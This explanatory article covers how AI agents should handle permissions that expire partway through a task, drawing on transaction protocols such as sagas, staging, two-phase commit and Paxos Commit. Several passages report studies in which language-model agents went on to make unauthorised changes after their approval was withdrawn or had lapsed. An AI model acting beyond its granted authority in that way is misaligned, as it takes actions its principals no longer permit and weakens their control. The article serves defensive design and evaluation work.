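# When an AI agent's permission expires partway through a task: atomic steps, compensating actions and grace periods

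## Half-finished work and expired permission

An AI agent uses a language model to choose the steps of a task and carries them out through outside services. It can reserve a room, pay an invoice, order goods or send mail. The person or firm behind the agent usually limits what it may do, and often for how long. A company might let an agent spend money on a project until five o'clock, or change a customer's account until the support ticket closes. Sometimes the permission expires when the agent has done only some of the steps. The company then has a half-finished task that the agent is no longer allowed to complete and perhaps not allowed to undo either.

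Database engineers worked out decades ago how to keep a group of changes from stopping halfway, and security engineers have long known how to make permissions expire. Neither group had to think much about the other's problem, because a typical database change takes milliseconds and a typical permission lasts hours. But an agent's task can last as long as its permission, or longer.

### Grants and credentials

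A *grant* is the permission that a person or organisation gives an agent, with its limits of scope, amount and time. The services the agent uses usually receive only a *credential*, the token or key by which a service recognises a grant, much as a hotel lock reads a key card and not the guest's booking. On the web the credential is often an access token under OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one program to act on their account with another without sharing a password. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

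A permission can end by *expiry*, at a time fixed in advance, or by *revocation*, when whoever granted it takes it back, which can happen at any moment. Expiry is easier to design for, because an agent that has a clock and knows the deadline can decline to start work at 16:59 that it cannot finish by 17:00.

An agent's credential can expire before its permission does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, describes an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks by ordering hardware, creating a personnel record and enrolling the person in benefits. The agent has permission for the whole task, but a short-lived token tied to a user's login session can expire and lock the agent out after it has ordered the hardware but before it has enrolled the person in benefits. The white paper proposes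 giving the agent a durable identity separate from the user's, but notes that anyone who steals such an identity can use it for a long time.

A token can also outlast the permission behind it, which is harder to notice. If the grant ends at 17:00 and the token works until 17:30, a service that checks only the token will accept unauthorized requests for half an hour. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this with coding agents that were given access to a file for one part of a job. A system that withdrew access when that part ended rejected all ten later attempts to use it, while an otherwise identical system that never withdrew access allowed all ten. The attempts were built into the test, so the result does not show how often agents try this, only that nothing stops them by default.

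Even a credential that expires on time may expire too late to stop an action the agent has already set up. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has left a message in a remote queue and a reservation with a provider. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process exit. Some time later, a remote worker picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed action. The token was used in the preparatory step, but nothing checked it before the last step went through.

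### Why half can be worse than nothing

A *transaction* is a group of steps that should succeed or fail together, and *atomicity* is the property that either all of them take effect or none does. For example, a bank transfer inside a single database takes $100 from one account and adds it to another. If the machine stops between those two steps, the software restores the first account's balance from its log, and nobody outside the transaction sees the $100 missing.

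Most of an agent's steps affect a *counterparty*, meaning anyone outside the agent's own organisation who deals with the agent and relies on what it does. A caterer who has already bought the food can't restore the money from a log. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example in which the limit is on spending rather than time. An agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at once. Both bookings succeed, but the total exceeds the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable. The agent has therefore spent €900 without delivering a trip, when going €100 over budget would have delivered one.

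A common practice in security is to refuse any action when permission is missing. This works for a single action because refusing it changes nothing, but a refusal partway through a sequence leaves the earlier steps in place and the task unfinished. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a run of agent steps as committing only if the task's conditions hold; otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them. But a compensating action, such as cancelling an order, also needs permission because it acts on somebody else's service. After expiry, the agent has that permission only if whoever wrote the grant provided for it in advance.

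### Why agents meet the problem so often

A payroll program runs the same steps every month, so its operator can set the permission to fit. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that split up a request, hand parts of it to other agents, change their plans after each observation and recover from failures along the way. No one knows at the start how many steps such an agent will take, so its operator can't confidently set the permission in the same way. A plan can also go stale while every call in it still passes its own check. OAuth and related protocols suit these agents poorly because, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, they settle whether a program may act for a user when the token is issued, but an agent keeps using that authority through a long session in which the safety of the next action depends on what has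 already happened.

Another difficulty is that a printer, a hotel and an email provider have no shared way to complete or cancel a task together. Banks and databases can use two-phase commit, a protocol in which all participants first guarantee that they can finish and then receive one common decision. The tools through which agents reach unconnected services do little to make up for the lack of such a protocol. Trofimov and Novikov examined how 98,291 tools use the standard descriptive labels of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between language models and outside services. Many tools had labels, but the labels give only coarse hints and cannot fully express any of the capabilities the two researchers judged necessary for safe recovery. A program cannot reliably tell from the labels whether it can reverse an action or check later whether the action took place.

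Agent software therefore tends to rely on the only signal it has, the tool's reply. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) criticizes common frameworks for treating that reply as the point when an effect becomes final. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the email. *Cordon* (2026) makes a similar objection, that there is no boundary between an agent's calls and their lasting effects. One established remedy is the saga, a sequence of separately committed steps, each paired with an action that compensates for it if the whole sequence fails.

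The reply may also never arrive, or it may be misleading. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that after a timeout the agent cannot reliably tell whether the action happened, and that a service can report success after applying only part of a request. An error message doesn't prove that the action failed either, a point that *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) traces back to the early design of remote procedure calls.

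### Authorization decay

Surapani and colleagues use the term *authorization decay* for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. This may happen because time passes, the user changes the instructions, the task finishes early, or the data becomes more sensitive. An expiry time on the token addresses part of the problem, but if the token expires mid-task, the agent has to seek permission again without recovering the purpose of the original permission. Asking for approval more often doesn't easily fix this, because people tire of the prompts and start giving broad standing approvals.

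*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gave five language models eighteen tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Some runs gave the agent no signal, some gave it a notice, and some gave it a tool for checking the current status. Each figure below is the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change. For Claude Fable 5, the counts cover only the runs that its provider did not refuse.

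| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The figures for runs without a signal overstate the models' carelessness, since in many of those runs the agent could not have found out about the change. But it could have discovered fourteen of the changes with tools it already had. Four of the models still went ahead without authority in 8 to 13 of those fourteen cases, and Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while no other model did so in more than half of its runs.

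These were mostly sudden changes. A fixed expiry should be easier to handle because the agent can know the deadline from the start, but that helps only if the agent has a clock and checks it, and the results with the status tool give little reason to assume it will. A notice also cannot stop a request that has already been sent. Of Qwen's fifteen unauthorised completions in the runs with a notice, twelve happened because the model sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. Santos-Grueiro also ran a small test of plain expiry, in which a service that checked only the state of the resource accepted a change under an expired approval in two runs out of two.

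Researchers have paid little attention to permissions that expire partway through a task. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 72 of 435 works on long-lived agents involve authority, and that those works have ways to grant and check a permission but almost none to let it expire over time. The survey counted papers, so commercial products may be better or worse.

### An event, a hall and a deadline of 17:00:00

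Suppose a firm gives its purchasing agent permission to spend up to $12,000 on a launch event, expiring at 17:00:00 that day. The agent first places a *hold* on a hall, a reservation that lapses unless someone confirms it in time.

| Time | Step | Cost | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:40 | The agent takes a hold on the hall | Free | The hold lapses at 18:00 |
| 16:50 | The agent orders printed displays | $3,000 | The printer starts at once and charges $1,200 on cancellation |
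| 16:59:58 | The agent sends the payment for the hall | $6,000 | The hall refunds within 24 hours, less $300 |
| 17:00:00 | The grant expires | | The agent has had no reply about the payment |
| 17:05 | Invitations to 200 guests are due to go out | | Nobody can recall them |

The agent's permission has run out with $3,000 of the budget left, since the hall and the displays come to $9,000. The firm would have lost nothing if the agent had done nothing all afternoon, and it might have had its event if the agent had been given a few more minutes.

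At 17:00:00, the agent does not know whether the $6,000 payment reached the hall. If it did, the firm has a venue, displays in production and no guests, and backing out of everything would cost $1,500. If the payment failed, the hall is held for the firm only until 18:00, after which the firm has $3,000 worth of displays and no venue for them. Cancelling the displays would cost $1,200. The payment may also still be queued and go through at 17:00:03 or at 17:20.

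If a payment leaves at 16:59:58 and the hall's bank accepts it at 17:00:03, does it fall within the grant? After expiry, may the agent ask the hall whether the money arrived, and may it send the payment again if the hall does not answer? Should it cancel the displays before it knows whether the payment arrived? If the firm had allowed a grace period, a fixed time after expiry in which the agent may still take certain named actions, would it have covered the invitations? Could the agent have taken the same steps in another order, or tied some of them together, so that it was in a better position at five o'clock? Who pays the $1,200 if the printer never saw the grant and began work in good faith? And at half past five, how could the firm confirm that none of the agent's actions are still in progress?

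## Sorting the steps by whether they can be undone

Before the agent started, the firm could have foreseen most of the trouble it had at five o'clock. It would have needed to list every step the agent might take and note when each one would leave the firm's control and what undoing it would then involve.

### Finding the commitment point

The *commitment point* of a step is the moment after which its effect goes ahead without any further check of permission. Santos-Grueiro defines it similarly, as the last point at which the system can still withhold an effect. The commitment point can come well before anyone notices the effect. If the firm's own software keeps the invitations and sends them at 17:05, their commitment point is 17:05, and the firm can drop them until then. But if the agent uploads them at 16:55 to a mailing service, with an instruction to send them ten minutes later, and the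 service does not check the grant again, the commitment point is 16:55. Cancelling the mailing after that would need separate permission.

The hall payment is harder to classify. The agent sends it at 16:59:58, and if nobody checks the grant after that, the payment passes its commitment point two seconds before expiry. If the hall's service checks the grant when it records the payment, the commitment point moves to 17:00:03 or whenever it does so. The firm can't tell which case applies from its own software, so it has to find out what the hall's service checks and when.

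### Four classes of effect

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Booking a ticket is reversible only at a cost if the airline charges for cancelling, and a settled payment is irreversible. The paper is about users who change their minds partway through a task, but its main argument also applies when permission expires. What it takes to undo a step depends on the step itself, so a better planner can't reduce it once the agent has acted. The designer can reduce it beforehand by choosing tools that allow cancellation or by leaving irreversible steps until late.

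Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues' system, also accounts for whether software can delay a step. The software can *hold back* some effects, such as a write to a local file, by preparing them and keeping them until the rest of the task is settled. Atomix similarly delays calls that send emails or transfer money until the end, because nobody can undo them afterwards. Software can therefore hold back some irreversible steps, and these are the steps most worth finding on the list.

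*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) sorts steps into just two classes and counts a step as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside help. Everything the purchasing agent does would then count as irreversible, since even releasing a hold involves the hall. This is a prudent default for unfamiliar tools, but it doesn't help the firm decide whether to cancel a $3,000 order at a cost of $1,200.

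A step's class can also change when the grant ends. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) allows an exact undo only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the actor already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The agent loses that authority when the grant ends. By the paper's definitions, most of the purchasing agent's finished steps would therefore move at 17:00:00 to the class one level short of irreversible, where recovery needs a human or an outside process. This follows from the definitions alone, because Waghmare and Sufi did not test changes of permission.

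For the launch event, the list might look like this. The last column assumes that the grant allows nothing after expiry.

| Step | Commitment point | Class before 17:00:00 | Position after 17:00:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on the hall | 16:40, when the hall records it | Reversible | Lapses by itself at 18:00 |
| Printed displays | 16:50, when the printer accepts the order | Reversible at a cost of $1,200 | The agent may no longer cancel |
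| Payment for the hall | 16:59:58, or later if the hall's service checks the grant | Reversible at a cost of $300 for 24 hours | The agent may no longer ask for the refund |
| Invitations | 17:05, if the firm's software keeps them until then | Able to be held back, irreversible once sent | The software can drop them without contacting anyone |

Only the hold and the unsent invitations can be safely abandoned without anyone's permission. The hold expires if no one acts, and dropping the invitations changes nothing outside the firm.

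The refund also has its own deadline. *POLAR* (2026), a method for blocking agent actions that would be too hard to reverse, gives a step that can be reversed only within a time limit or other bound its full score while that bound holds and zero afterward. If the step can only be compensated, the method multiplies the score by one minus a weight for the loss. If the firm used the share of the price it would lose as that weight, the hall payment would score 1 − 300/6,000 = 0.95 and the displays 1 − 1,200/3,000 = 0.6. A day later, the hall payment would score zero because its refund deadline would have passed.

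### What a wrong class does

Suppose somebody labels the invitations reversible because the firm's email tool has a delete function. The software would send them at once and, if the task failed, delete only the firm's own copies, leaving 200 guests with theirs. If somebody labelled the displays free to cancel, an agent might order from three printers, keep the quickest and leave the firm owing $2,400 to the other two. Overly cautious labels do less damage, but an agent that treated the hold on the hall as irreversible would leave it until the end, and another customer might take the room.

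Labelling tools correctly is difficult even for people who set out to do it. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as allowing exact restoration. They could compare their labels with those implied by the tools' own descriptive hints for 481 tools, and 118 differed. The hints cannot express "reversible at a cost", so all 13 tools they could compare in that class got a different label. For ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled irreversible, the hints implied that the tool changes nothing.

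Their own labels aren't a reliable standard either. Sufi later reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label and 67 were stricter. He approved most of them in batches from the system's proposals, so we can't tell from the review which set is right. It does show how much a label depends on what the labeller counts as an effect, for instance whether an automatic notification makes a change irreversible.

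Whether a step can be undone also depends on the circumstances. When the two researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain form field, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In another experiment, they restored a file from a saved copy after a second person had edited it, which erased that person's work every time. Similarly, a firm that cancels a print order could lose the name badges a colleague has since added to it. For each step, the list should record who can undo it, until when, and what must stay unchanged in the meantime.

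### How Atomix holds effects back

Holding effects back is called *staging*. The agent calls a tool as usual, but the software stores the request, gives the agent a placeholder reply and sends the request only when the whole task is ready. Staging happens inside the firm, unlike a hold, which the hall keeps on its own books and other customers can notice.

Atomix puts a small piece of code, an adapter, between the agent and each tool. For each call, the adapter records which resources the call reads or changes, the class of its effect, an identifier that prevents duplicates, and how to release or undo the effect. Reversible calls run immediately, even if undoing them has a cost, because the agent often needs the real answer to continue, such as whether the hall is free on Thursday. Atomix holds back calls that it can delay or that nobody can undo.

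Once every call has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agent's work) *seals* the transaction, after which nothing may be added to it. If a late effect occurs anyway, Atomix aborts the transaction.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for earlier work on the same resources. Atomix numbers the work in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only when

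frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

The orchestrator advances a resource's frontier to a number only after all lower-numbered work on that resource has finished. Suppose another of the firm's agents had already started changing the date of the hall booking. Its work is number 7, and the launch event is number 8, so the invitations wait until number 7 is done. If the date changed, Atomix detects that the launch-event agent relied on an old version, then aborts and retries that agent's work so that guests don't receive the wrong date.

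If the transaction then commits, Atomix releases the staged effects and treats the reversible ones as final. If it aborts, Atomix discards the staged effects and runs the compensating actions for any effects already carried out. It also marks each effect as cleanly undone, leaked or unresolved, so an operator knows where to look.

### How well Atomix worked

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated shop customers. They made 30% of tool calls fail and counted a task as clean only if it succeeded and left no duplicates or unfinished repairs. In a separate test, they tried 500 times with each method to make a real mail and message service deliver messages from aborted tasks.

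| Method | Clean retail tasks | Invalid messages leaked, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 7% | 400 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 3% | 0 |
| No transaction handling | 0% | 500 |

Checkpoint and replay saves the agent's state and reruns the work from there after a failure. On the retail tasks, it succeeded 16 times out of 30 and Atomix 17, a difference that is not statistically significant. It does much worse with messages, because rerunning the work can send them again. Every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix did not get its zero by refusing to send.

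Two other methods also leaked nothing, but only because the researchers had written special handling for the email tool. The method that tries and then confirms needed about 50 lines of code per tool, and the one that locks and logs needed about 30, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. So for irreversible messages, Atomix's advantage is that it needs less code per tool. The researchers wrote simplified versions of all the competing methods themselves, so the table doesn't rank commercial products.

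Results varied widely by type of failure. When the only fault was a lost reply after the action had taken effect, at a rate of 10%, Atomix finished 63% of tasks cleanly, checkpoint and replay 57%, and the rest between 20% and 43%. The purchasing agent faces this kind of uncertainty at 17:00:00, when it has sent $6,000 and received no reply. When the only fault was duplicate delivery, the agent with no transaction handling did best, at 73%. When failures came in bursts, Atomix's lead over that agent shrank to 7 points, 67% to 60%. With 30 tasks in each of these groups, differences of this size could be chance.

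Waiting for earlier work prevented conflicts when four agents tried to cancel and change the same orders at once. Atomix allowed no conflicting changes in 100 runs, while locking each call separately allowed almost five per run. Locking the entire workflow was equally safe but made agents wait even when they were working on different orders. A final test combined competing agents with failures and irreversible confirmations. With 30% of calls failing, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean, and three of the other methods came within three percentage points.

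All of this depends on correct labels. In a test that deliberately gave the message tool a label other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 invalid messages were sent. In another set of 200 trials, a wrong class let through 17 irreversible effects, and a missing compensating action let through 35. Describing the affected resources too narrowly led to 66 conflicting changes, while describing them too broadly caused no errors and only made agents wait more.

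### Cordon's joint check before release

Atomix itself checks only whether the technical conditions for releasing an effect hold. The firm can supply an optional check of whether the effect is proper. Atomix committed all 22 of the researchers' improper transactions without such a check and none with one. *Cordon* makes this check part of its rule for release.

Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. Changes to files go into a shadow copy that the agent can read and nobody else sees. Outward actions such as messages and requests to other services go into an outbox, where each entry carries its destination, its content, its authorisation and a record of the earlier results it draws on. The rule for committing a transaction T is

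commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D), where Cₜ = (Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

T may commit only if it satisfies the constraints at time t, its outward effects (E) are still in the outbox, and the software can still restore the files it has written or deleted (W and D). The constraints are the user's current intent, the agent's current authority (Aₜ) and the current policy, which the software considers together for the whole task. Because Aₜ covers only authority held at time t, it excludes a grant that was valid when the agent prepared the payment but ended before the payment left the outbox.

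By five o'clock, Atomix would have taken the hold, ordered the displays and paid for the hall, keeping back only the invitations. Cordon would have kept all four actions in the outbox. The firm would owe nothing, but it would have no hold on the hall and could not tell whether the hall was still free. Cordon's approach suits tasks in which outward actions come at the end, such as studying log files and then posting a summary. It suits a chain of bookings less well, because each booking depends on somebody else's answer to the one before.

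To test the joint check, the researchers wrote 45 workflows that are harmful only when several steps are combined. In one, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and sends the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks harmless by itself. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped all 45, while versions of existing defences, including prompt guards, restrictions on individual tools, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, noticed 5 afterwards and missed 26.

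That comparison somewhat favours Cordon because the researchers designed the workflows around the weakness it addresses. They also paired each of nine kinds of defence with only five workflows, and didn't test several defences together. Cordon didn't lower the agent's scores on ordinary work. On harmless tasks from τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, it scored 100% either way. In the risky workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every flagged action, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon, so a firm with a deadline has to allow for the delay.

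The rollback tests ran five scripted failures three times each. Cordon undid the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left nothing behind, and allowed the work to resume in all 15 trials. The restore and reset commands in Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to files, left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not resume in any trial. Adding Git's clean-up command allowed the work to resume in 12 of 15 trials, and altered file permissions caused the other three failures. These results concern files on the firm's own computer, and restoring those files would not undo outside actions, such as a printer cutting the boards.

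### Where staging falls short

Neither team tested an expiring grant. Atomix's invalid messages came from tasks that had aborted because of a failed tool, an abandoned alternative plan, outdated information, a veto from the optional check, or a timeout. The timeout concerns a slow call, not the end of a permission. Two of Cordon's nine rules mention time, one limiting authority to a period and the other tying a human approval to a time window, but none of the 45 workflows has a grant that runs out. The survey *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of its 435 works, and found none that measured whether an agent can undo the effects of its tools after its authority has lapsed.

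The closest thing to such a test is a pair of runs in which Santos-Grueiro used Atomix with an expired approval. The change met all of Atomix's own conditions for release, so it went through. When Santos-Grueiro added a check of the approval, Atomix blocked the change both times. Two runs are enough to show that staging enforces a deadline only if somebody adds it to the conditions for release.

Staging can use up the remaining time. A transaction completed at 16:58 may still be waiting at 17:00 because another agent hasn't finished with the same booking. Mohammadi and colleagues confirmed that if the orchestrator stops advancing a frontier, every transaction on that resource waits indefinitely. A firm that stages work therefore needs a cut-off time for waiting transactions as well as for the work itself.

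Staging also does not hide the reversible steps that the software has already carried out. In Atomix, the printer sees the order at 16:50 and starts work, whatever the firm later decides about the transaction. If the optional check blocks release at 17:00:00 because the grant has ended, Atomix will try to cancel the displays and get the hall payment back, but the agent will no longer have permission to do either.

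The release can also stop halfway. Atomix sends irreversible effects one after another, so if the mail server fails for good after 120 invitations, 80 guests don't get one and the 120 already sent can't be recalled. The deadline can also interrupt a release that begins at 16:59:59. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out. Keeping the outbox in a database doesn't remove the problem. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) points out that a database can save its list of pending effects in one step but can't make a remote service carry them out in that same step. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, only a commit protocol built into the services would remove the problem.

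## Making several steps take effect together

Databases have had such a commit protocol, two-phase commit, since the 1970s. If the hall and the printer both supported it, the firm's own software would be the *coordinator*, the program that collects the participants' promises and makes one decision for all of them. The firm would end up with both the hall and the displays or with neither.

### Votes and log records

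The coordinator asks each company whether it can go ahead, and each votes yes or no. If both vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit. If either votes no, the coordinator aborts everything. Crashes make this difficult because a machine that restarts has to work out what it had agreed to do. Each side therefore keeps a log on disk and writes certain records to it before sending certain messages. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes the order of these writes and messages for an experimental IBM database.

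| Sender | Message | What the sender must write to disk first |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Can you commit? | Nothing |
| Hall or printer | Yes | Its promise, with the coordinator's identity |
| Coordinator | Commit | The decision to commit |
| Hall or printer | Acknowledged | The decision it has received |

The transaction commits for both the hall and the displays when the coordinator's decision is safely on disk, even though neither company has received it yet. Once both companies have acknowledged the decision, the coordinator can delete its record of the transaction.

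Reversing the order of writing and sending would break the protocol. If the hall voted yes and crashed before recording its promise, it would find nothing in its log on restarting and would abort. Meanwhile the coordinator, which had the hall's vote, might have told the printer to start.

A company that votes no can drop the work at once, since its vote settles the outcome. According to *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of the 1987 textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, a participant may abort by itself only before it votes yes. Suppose the hall votes yes at 16:59:58, hears nothing, and gives the room to another customer at 17:01. The coordinator may have committed at 16:59:59 and told the printer, which is now cutting boards. The hall can't tell this from its own records, so after voting yes it is *in doubt* and has to keep the room free until it learns the decision.

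The hall can at least ask the printer for the decision. If the printer has heard it, the printer passes it on. If the printer hasn't voted yet, it can abort and tell the hall to do the same. But if the printer has also voted yes and is waiting for the decision, both stay blocked until they can reach the coordinator. Better design can't remove this risk entirely. *Distributed Recovery* argues that a protocol without any period of doubt would need each participant to cast its vote and learn everyone else's at the same instant, which is generally impossible over a network.

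### When the grant ends during the protocol

Two-phase commit checks whether the participants are able to finish, but its rules don't cover permission. If permission expires at 17:00:00, the effect depends on how far the protocol has got.

If the grant ends before the hall has voted, little harm is done, because the hall hasn't promised anything. The hall can vote no, or the coordinator can stop waiting and abort. Either way, the firm gets neither the hall nor the displays, and nobody has to undo anything.

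Suppose both companies vote yes at 16:59:58 and the coordinator still hasn't decided when the grant expires. Neither company can withdraw at that point, because it can't tell whether the coordinator committed in the last two seconds. The coordinator can still abort for everyone, as long as it hasn't written the commit record. If it crashes before deciding, both companies stay in doubt until it restarts, finds no decision in its log and aborts. In Mohan and colleagues' basic protocol, a recovered machine also answers "abort" when a participant asks about a transaction it has no record of. A crash before the decision can therefore keep the hall waiting past five o'clock, but it can't lead to a purchase.

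If the coordinator records its decision at 16:59:59 and the message reaches the hall at 17:00:03, the transaction has already committed and the hall must carry it out. But if the message travels under the agent's token and the hall's server rejects expired tokens, the hall will discard the decision it is waiting for, while the printer may have received its copy in time. The hall's server should accept a decision about a transaction it has already voted on even if the token has expired, provided it can verify that the coordinator sent it. In Mohan and colleagues' protocol, a participant that recovers from a crash in doubt also keeps contacting the coordinator until it gets an answer, and this inquiry need not use the agent's token.

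### Whether a yes vote should bind after expiry

The best reason to hold the hall to its vote after 17:00:00 is that the printer committed because everyone had promised. The printer may not hear the decision until 17:00:03, so a promise that lapses at 17:00:00 is of little use to it. Clock errors make the problem worse. If the hall's clock ran three seconds fast, the hall would release the room at 16:59:57, and the coordinator could still commit two seconds later. It also seems fair to honour the vote, since the agent chose the hall and agreed the price while it had permission.

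However, the firm presumably set a deadline so that it would know by five o'clock what it had committed to. The hall's vote means only that the hall can deliver, not that the firm still wants to buy. If the vote extended the firm's permission, a slow coordinator could commit the firm to $9,000 the next morning under a grant that had ended the evening before. Cordon's release rule would forbid this, because it requires authority at the time of the commit.

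A design can meet both concerns if each vote binds only the party that casts it. The hall stays bound until it receives the decision. The firm's coordinator checks the grant immediately before writing the commit record, and aborts if the grant has ended. Every participant then gets the same outcome, and the firm makes no new commitment after 17:00:00 unless the grant ends between the check and the write. A designer can also have the participants vote on both whether they can finish and whether the permission still holds.

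The drawback of this arrangement is that the coordinator will abandon a transaction that every participant was ready to complete at 17:00:01. A firm that wants those few extra seconds should include them in the grant. Otherwise the actual deadline depends on how fast the coordinator is that day.

### Forced decisions

A hall that is in doubt at five may still be in doubt on Saturday, when someone else wants the room. Transaction software often lets a participant stop waiting. It commits or rolls back by itself, records which it chose, and compares that with the coordinator's decision if one ever arrives. Engineers call this a *heuristic decision*, though "guess" would be closer. If the guess matches, no harm follows. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* lists four outcomes that software reports when things go wrong, which for the launch event would look like this:

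| Outcome | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Heuristic rollback | The coordinator decided to commit, but the hall, the printer or both had already backed out |
| Heuristic commit | The coordinator decided to abort, but both had already gone ahead |
| Heuristic mixed | One has gone ahead and the other has backed out |
| Heuristic hazard | The printer's choice is known, and nobody can establish the hall's |

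People mostly do repairs by hand, because software would have to understand what a hall and a set of displays are for before it could choose a remedy. Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions* recommends letting the database recover automatically unless there is a pressing reason to intervene, such as a network failure that nobody can fix soon enough. Even then, it advises the administrator to consult colleagues at the other sites, since a wrong choice can cause inconsistencies that are hard to trace.

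Forcing an outcome also takes permission. Oracle's *Manually Overriding In-Doubt Transactions* lists one privilege for rolling back one's own in-doubt transaction and a broader one for rolling back somebody else's. The purchasing agent would have neither after 17:00:00 unless the firm had provided for it. The hall's software should not force a rollback just because the grant has ended. The expiry means that the agent may not start anything new, but it doesn't show what the coordinator decided at 16:59:59.

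### Paxos Commit and Cornus

Much of the blocking comes from keeping the decision on one machine. An older remedy, three-phase commit, adds a round of messages before the final decision so the participants can often finish without the coordinator. It handles crashed machines but not a network that splits in two. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), it is often better to keep two-phase commit and run each participant on a group of machines that keeps working when some of them fail. Google's Spanner database does this, as *Consus* (2016) describes.

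*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) spreads the decision to commit or abort over several machines. It uses Paxos, a procedure that lets a group of machines agree on a single value even if some of them fail. With 2F + 1 machines, the group can lose any F and continue. In Paxos Commit, the group settles each participant's vote separately, and the transaction commits if every settled vote is yes. Any machine that takes over as leader can read the votes from the surviving majority. If it finds no vote from a participant, it can propose "aborted" on that participant's behalf, and the group accepts this unless it may already have settled on a yes.

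The extra safety costs messages. For N participants, with as many of the roles as possible sharing machines, the two protocols need

two-phase commit: 3N − 3
Paxos Commit: N(F + 3) − 3

With five participants, two-phase commit uses 12 messages, and Paxos Commit uses 17 to protect against one failure. A faster version of Paxos Commit uses 20 messages but removes one step of waiting. If F = 0, the formula for Paxos Commit reduces to the one for two-phase commit, and Gray and Lamport show that two-phase commit is essentially Paxos Commit with a single machine making the record.

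Paxos Commit needs control over how the machines copy data among themselves, which cloud storage customers don't usually have. *Cornus* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) gets a similar effect with ordinary cloud storage. Each participant writes its vote to a log in storage that all the others can reach, and the transaction commits as soon as every participant has recorded a yes. The coordinator doesn't record a separate decision. A participant that times out tries to write "abort" into each of the others' logs, using an operation that succeeds only if the log has no entry for that transaction. Suppose the hall times out waiting for the printer. If the printer hasn't voted, the hall's "abort" stands, and the printer finds it there later. If the printer has already voted yes, the operation returns that vote to the hall instead, and once the hall has seen a yes from everyone, it can treat the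 transaction as committed.

Cornus still blocks if nobody can reach the storage, but a database that keeps its data there could not do anything useful then either. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Cornus was up to 1.9 times as fast as two-phase commit. That advantage disappeared on one of the two storage services when the researchers kept the participants' votes and private data under separate access controls, as two unrelated companies would want. The two protocols were then about equally fast with two machines, and Cornus ran at 0.8 times the speed of two-phase commit with eight.

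Paxos Commit and Cornus handle the failure of a coordinator, but they don't restore a grant that has lapsed. With either protocol, the hall can find out at 17:20 what the participants decided, but the agent still has no permission to decide anything.

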